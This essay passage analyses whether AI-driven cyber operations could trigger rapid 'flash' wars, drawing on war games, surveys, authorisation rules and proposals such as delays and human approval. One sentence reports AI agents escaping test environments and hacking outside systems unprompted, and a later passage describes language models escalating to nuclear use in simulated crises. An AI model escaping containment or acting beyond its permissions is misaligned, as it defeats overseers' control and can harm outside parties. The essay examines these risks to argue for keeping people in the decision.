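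State hackers are already using this kind of automation. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports two cases from that autumn. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that a China-linked group had used an AI-powered tool called Artex to target more than 200 organisations in 14 countries in 11 days. Google's researchers described another China-linked group that used automated security-testing tools and got deep into a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes. These cases are better evidence than a laboratory test because the victims were real, but they concern break-ins, and neither involved an automated counterattack. In the same week, hackers caused physical damage by tampering with refrigerators at dozens of European grocery stores and spoiling the food, but no clear evidence linked that attack to AI.

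So AI has eased part of Maschmeyer's trade-off. Sandworm took months to study a network, get in and move through it. That work can now take hours or less, and one group can do it to many targets at once. There is much less evidence that AI gives attackers better control. An attacker still has to know what will happen when it switches off an unfamiliar machine, and the published tests do not measure damage to bystanders. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked outside systems without instructions to do so.

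Even the new speeds are slow compared with stock trading. If every counterattack required a fresh break-in, and each break-in took 15 minutes, two automated systems could make only four moves between them in an hour. To exchange attacks within seconds, each side would need to have already broken into the other's networks and left its weapons ready. Governments try to do this. Neslony describes how the United States keeps continuous access to adversaries' networks and places tools there before a crisis, but he adds that such footholds are fragile and often unusable when needed. A cruder reply, such as flooding the attacking computers with traffic, could start at once because it needs no break-in. It would also do less lasting harm.

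### Blocking an attack and striking back

Most automation in cyber defence stays inside the defender's own network. Keith Alexander, a former head of the National Security Agency (NSA), told the Senate in 2015 that the Pentagon had 15,000 separate networks to protect and that patching them by hand took months. He wanted this done without human involvement. This is sensible, because a bad patch may break the defender's own computers but gives a foreign government no reason to retaliate.

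Automated hacking back crosses into someone else's network, and that boundary is usually clear. Brumley's team built a tool that blurs it by hiding an attack inside a working software patch. Any opponent who took the patch apart to study it would infect their own machine. The defender would not have to enter the opponent's network, and no person would order the attack at the time it happened. Scharre reports that the team did not use the tool in the 2016 contest.

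The best-known claim that a government was planning automated hacking back predates Scharre's book. In an interview with James Bamford, published by Wired in August 2014, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme in development called MonsterMind. He said it would look for the start of a foreign cyberattack in internet traffic, block it, and be able to strike back without human involvement. He objected that attackers can disguise their location, so a counterattack could hit an innocent country.

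Snowden's account is the only public evidence for that last ability. It describes a plan, so it is consistent with Scharre's finding in 2018 that there was no publicly known case. No confirmed case has come to light since. The operations that governments acknowledge look more like the FBI's action against Coreflood, where people made the decision. In December 2023, for instance, the FBI obtained a court's permission before removing Chinese malware from hundreds of American routers.

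Two officials Scharre interviewed disagreed about where automation should stop. Bradford Tousley, a DARPA office director, accepted autonomy in cyberspace only for defence. Robert Work, two levels above him, would also let a machine launch "a cyber counter attack". He compared this to Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, and to other cases where "all of the people who are coming at you are bad guys."

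The comparison is weak on that point. A missile flying at a ship is hostile whoever fired it, and shooting it down harms nobody else, but striking back at a hijacked computer can harm its owner. Sandworm sent its 2014 emails from a Portuguese university's server, so an automated system that struck back at the sender would have hit the university.

Work knew that something like this could happen. In his scenario, the machine's counterattack disables an aeroplane's controls and the aeroplane crashes, although nobody had decided to shoot it down. He wanted scientists, ethicists and lawyers to develop safeguards, with human supervisors as the last of them, rather than have the Pentagon avoid such systems. But in his example, the harm is done before any supervisor knows the aeroplane is involved.

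### Who may order a counterattack

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons that Scharre's team drafted, does not settle the disagreement, because it exempts cyber weapons. He says the reason was bureaucratic, since a new policy on autonomy was already hard to pass and adding cyber operations would probably have blocked it. A revision in January 2023 kept the exemption. The directive requires a special senior review before the military develops or fields certain autonomous weapons, but not for software that could shut down a foreign power station.

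Other American rules govern who may approve an operation. President Obama's 2012 directive required the president's approval for any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allows the president to delegate approval of some time-sensitive operations to the secretary of defense. The same year, Congress passed a law that allows the president and the secretary to authorise Cyber Command to act in foreign networks against a continuing campaign of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The memorandum and the detailed orders under it are classified. Nothing public indicates that any president has delegated the decision to software, though no public rule clearly forbids it.

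Japan has one of the more explicit systems among American allies for authorising cyber responses. A law passed in May 2025 allows its police and armed forces to enter and disable servers used in an attack. They normally need an independent commission's approval first, but in an emergency they can act and report afterwards. China and Russia have not published comparable rules on who may order a cyber counterattack, so outsiders don't know whether either would let a machine decide.

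In the United States there is pressure to approve operations faster. Neslony complains that operations stay slow when every significant action needs a senior official's consent. He would give operators authority in advance, within set limits, as the military already does for the specialists who call in air strikes for ground troops. A person would still decide each time. But he also wants AI agents to do the reconnaissance, check the access and select the tools. The operator would then be approving a machine-prepared attack within minutes, with little time to check whose computer it would hit.

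## Would fast cyber exchanges leave leaders too little time to decide?

A cyberattack that takes seconds does not by itself require a response in seconds. Software can switch off a power station before anyone in government hears about it, but a war also requires a decision to retaliate, and that decision can often wait. Once the damage is done, a government usually gains little by replying within a minute instead of a week. Leaders would have too little time only if a fast exchange made waiting look dangerous or settled the outcome before they could act.

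### How speed could rush a decision

Software with authority to strike back could make the decision for leaders. Suppose hackers attack country A through a hijacked hospital server in country B, and A's software disables the server. B's government sees an attack by A on a hospital. A's leaders didn't order the strike, but they now have to find out what their software did and persuade B that it was a mistake before B responds. They may not know how much time they have, because B decides when to respond.

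An intrusion into military networks puts a different kind of pressure on leaders, because they find it hard to tell spying from preparation for an attack. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham describe how the United States or China might respond with force if it discovered such an intruder during a crisis between them. If the intruder is in the nuclear command system, leaders may also fear that their missiles won't launch when ordered. The intruder may have been there for a year, but the pressure starts when defenders find it, and they search hardest during a crisis.

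Governments may also hurry because they fear losing a cyber weapon. A way into an enemy's network works only until the enemy closes it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay, who argue that a state with such access has a reason to act before losing it, perhaps with conventional forces too. Automated patching would shorten the time available, so although it is purely defensive, it gives the other side a reason to act early in a crisis.

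Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argued in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the same cyber weapons can have opposite effects at different times. In relative peace, they relieve pressure by giving leaders a nonlethal way to respond. In an acute crisis, they can tempt leaders to strike first. Nearly all the evidence comes from peacetime, so it may not show how leaders would act in a crisis.

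### Evidence of restraint

People seem less eager to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical one that does the same harm. In a study they reported in Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described an attack on US infrastructure to almost 1,100 Americans, varying its means and severity. When the described attack killed thousands, 42% supported airstrikes in reply to a cyberattack, 55% in reply to a conventional attack and 62% in reply to a nuclear one. Kreps and Schneider suggest that respondents may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, in which case some of their restraint might disappear after a real one.

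Doubt about who carried out an attack also makes people less willing to retaliate. *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (Georgia Tech, 2024) describes a survey of 2,025 people in which support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell. A typical question compared an attack that had a 70% chance of being China's with one that had a 40% chance of being Britain's. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes another experiment, which asked 800 people how to respond in a cyber crisis. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% wanted to go further. But these respondents weren't leaders, and they didn't risk losing an arsenal by waiting.

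Real cyber incidents have also tended not to escalate. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year. Of those responses, 54 were low-level, such as defacing a website. Responses in general tended to match the severity of the original attack or fall below it, so the multiplier in the earlier arithmetic was usually 1 or less.

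A later version of the dataset covers 433 incidents up to 2020. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, 61% were espionage and only 10.7% were attempts to degrade or destroy something. None scored above 6 on a ten-point severity scale, where 10 means mass death.

That is a reassuring record, but 433 incidents cannot rule out a rare disaster. If an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, then by a standard rule of thumb the upper limit on its probability, with 95% confidence, is about 3/*n*, or 0.7% per incident here. At roughly 21 incidents a year, the data are still compatible with one very severe incident every seven years. The calculation assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which automation makes doubtful. A one-year window for retaliation also does not distinguish a reply after an hour from one after 11 months.

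Erica and Shawn Lonergan give the fullest explanation of why cyber operations rarely escalate. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) argues that a government may have no suitable cyber weapon ready when it wants to retaliate, that such weapons have uncertain and often small effects, that using one may sacrifice something more valuable, and that limited harm gives the victim little reason to reply with bombs. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* adds that secrecy gives both governments "breathing room", because a victim that has not told the public about an attack has less need to be seen responding. The book makes a narrow exception for threats to nuclear command systems.

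The Lonergans' argument fits the events of June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump cancelled airstrikes at the last minute and allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computers instead, though he had once complained, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, that his advisers' cyber plans would get him into a war. Iran responded only in cyberspace, according to War on the Rocks. *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan 2022) points out that cyber operations also played a negligible part in the opening weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia was already fighting by then, so that case is better evidence of the limits of cyber weapons than of whether they start wars.

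Michael Fischerkeller, a defence researcher, doubted that any of this applies to the most dangerous case, a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. In the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* (2022), he wrote that there was no experience of cyber operations in such a crisis and that academic research gave no basis for confidence about one.

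This evidence is also hard to apply to a flash war because most of the restraint comes from people choosing not to act. Secrecy eases the pressure to respond only if someone can decide to keep quiet, and a spy agency protects its access to a network only if someone considers whether a counterattack would jeopardize it. A program would take these things into account only if its designers had built it to do so.

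### NotPetya

NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread from Ukraine to 65 countries, is the best real-world test of whether rapid cyber damage forces leaders to decide quickly. Within hours of its release on 27 June 2017, it crippled the networks of the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. The British and American governments did not do so publicly until February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. The United States announced sanctions the following month, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. No government is known to have replied with force.

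The investigation explains only part of the delay. The Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded by November 2017 that Russian military intelligence was responsible, but the US government took about three more months to say so publicly. It could wait because the damage was already done, and Maersk had to rebuild its network whether or not anyone named the culprit.

This is good evidence that leaders can take their time deciding how to respond to even a very costly attack when waiting doesn't make things worse. But NotPetya didn't strike during a crisis between nuclear powers, and most of its victims outside Ukraine were probably not its intended targets. Leaders who expected a further attack to blind their early-warning satellites within the hour would have had a much harder choice.

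### War games on nuclear command

Schneider and colleagues ran a game in which 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In the first scenario, a neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbour invades and readies its nuclear forces.

The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could stop the enemy from launching its nuclear missiles. They told others that the enemy had such a weapon to use against them. The rest were in both conditions or neither.

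| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert during the border crisis | Used nuclear weapons after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Had the weapon and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Vulnerable teams feared losing control of their own missiles, but this did not push them into firing first. Many players said it made them more careful because they doubted their weapons would work. Teams with a cyber weapon were more dangerous. After the invasion, 82% of teams that had the weapon but were not vulnerable used it, as did 92% of teams that had it and were vulnerable, often as part of a wider effort to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces. Over 30% of teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. Overconfidence seems to have driven the riskiest decisions more than panic did.

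Worryingly, vulnerability did lead many teams to try to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating the launch decision in advance or automating it. One team ordered its junior commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its command network, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Under that order, a cyber operation lasting seconds could start a nuclear war without any further decision by the leaders. The players who wrote it were not short of time, since the two scenarios together took about three hours.

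The percentages come from small groups, so 21% is only about half a dozen teams. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be, and no team faced a live opponent.

### Language models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The corresponding figure for the human teams after the invasion was 9%, although the rules and scenarios differed too much for a strict comparison.

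In his most relevant result, GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive in games with a known turn limit. A turn limit is not the same as having too few minutes to think, and newer models may behave differently. Still, a leader with little time might be especially inclined to ask a model for advice, and would probably mention the deadline.

Payne's models responded to each other, but one turn at a time and in the role of heads of government. None of these studies tested two automated cyber defences that could both counterattack while human leaders tried to catch up. Such an experiment looks feasible, since DARPA had machines attacking and defending at once in 2016. Researchers could add two teams of human leaders, tell them about the exchange a few minutes late, and measure how often they worked out who started it.

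### Telling an accident from an attack

Before leaders can work out who started a cyberattack, they have to establish that there was one. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate technology failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (November 2026) that officials and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

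That explanation is easy to accept in a quiet week but could be harder to accept in a crisis. Suppose a cluster of failures like this is 500 times as likely in a week with a coordinated attack as in a week without one. If the chance of an attack in an ordinary week is 1 in 10,000, the failures raise it to about 5%. If a standoff over Taiwan has raised the starting chance to 1 in 100, the same failures raise it to about 83%. Software set to strike back when the chance of an attack exceeds 80% would do nothing in the ordinary week but would strike in the crisis, even though the evidence from the networks was the same.

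With more time, investigators could replace that estimate with facts. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Once investigators know that a patch caused an outage, they can stop treating it as evidence of an attack. But they have to examine the system first, and a government that feared an attack would probably patch even faster, causing more of the outages it was trying to interpret.

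### Keeping time to decide

The simplest protection is to let software act freely inside its own network but require a person's approval for any action on a foreign computer. Military planners could object that this leaves attackers free to keep working from abroad. For instance, a flood of traffic can overwhelm a network's connection before the defender's own filters can help. But internet providers upstream can often filter such a flood without anyone attacking its source. Rivals could not verify the limit, because a software change could remove it, but a country would benefit even without their trust, because software that never counterattacks on its own cannot take part in an automated exchange of attacks.

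A narrower rule would forbid automated attacks on nuclear command systems. The war games suggest that governments would struggle to keep even this rule, and software may break it by accident because conventional and nuclear forces can share networks. Schneider and colleagues recommend making nuclear networks more resilient, with fewer central hubs and more alternative connections. Attackers would then have less reason to strike because they would be less sure of success.

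Some militaries will want automated counterattacks, but they could still require a delay before any response leaves their own network. If one side must wait an hour before each counterattack, the two sides can complete at most 24 rounds in a day, compared with 8,640 at 10 seconds a round. The slower side limits the pace of the exchange, so one government can slow it without the other's agreement.

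*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) suggests that leaders might call off a cyber operation if they had time to reconsider. In an experiment of 394 games with 1,090 players, each player chose an action, heard any threats from the others and could then change the plan. Players gave up planned cyber operations as readily as planned conventional attacks. The game let them reconsider between choosing and acting, but an instant counterattack would not.

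An hour's delay gives the enemy time to do more damage or to close the opening that the counterattack needs. Isolating machines would limit the damage, and losing an opening is usually better than striking the wrong country, though a commander already at war would find that argument much less persuasive. If the software strikes when the hour runs out, leaders have had only a warning, so it is safer for the software to cancel the counterattack unless someone approves it.

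Leaders could spend part of the hour on a hotline. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use their crisis links for cyber incidents, and the Obama administration used one in October 2016 to warn Moscow about election interference. A call can't establish who is guilty, because guilty and innocent governments would both deny the attack, and an honest answer might expose a spying operation. But the caller can ask the other side to shut down a particular server, which is easier to check and stops that source of damage whoever was behind it. The other side may also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when he declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

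Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. Before a crisis, governments would tell each other about their military systems that use AI, especially those in the field, so that an accident would be less likely to be mistaken for an attack. He models the proposal on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies shared information to prevent misunderstandings. He thinks that agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

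He raises the main objections himself. Outsiders can't observe how autonomous a system is, disclosure could reveal capabilities or help a rival improve its own systems, and the agreement would work best in peacetime. He replies that even rivals want to avoid an accidental war, which gives them a reason to notify each other.

Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle to an agreement in cyberspace than at sea. A navy can often reveal where a destroyer is without much harm, but a government that reveals its hidden access to a foreign network will probably lose that access the same day. Governments could leave hidden access out of the agreement and report only accidents. If one government's software hit a foreign hospital, it would admit this, identify the code and explain how to remove it. The victim would already have a copy of the code, so the admission would give away less than it would have before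 the accident.
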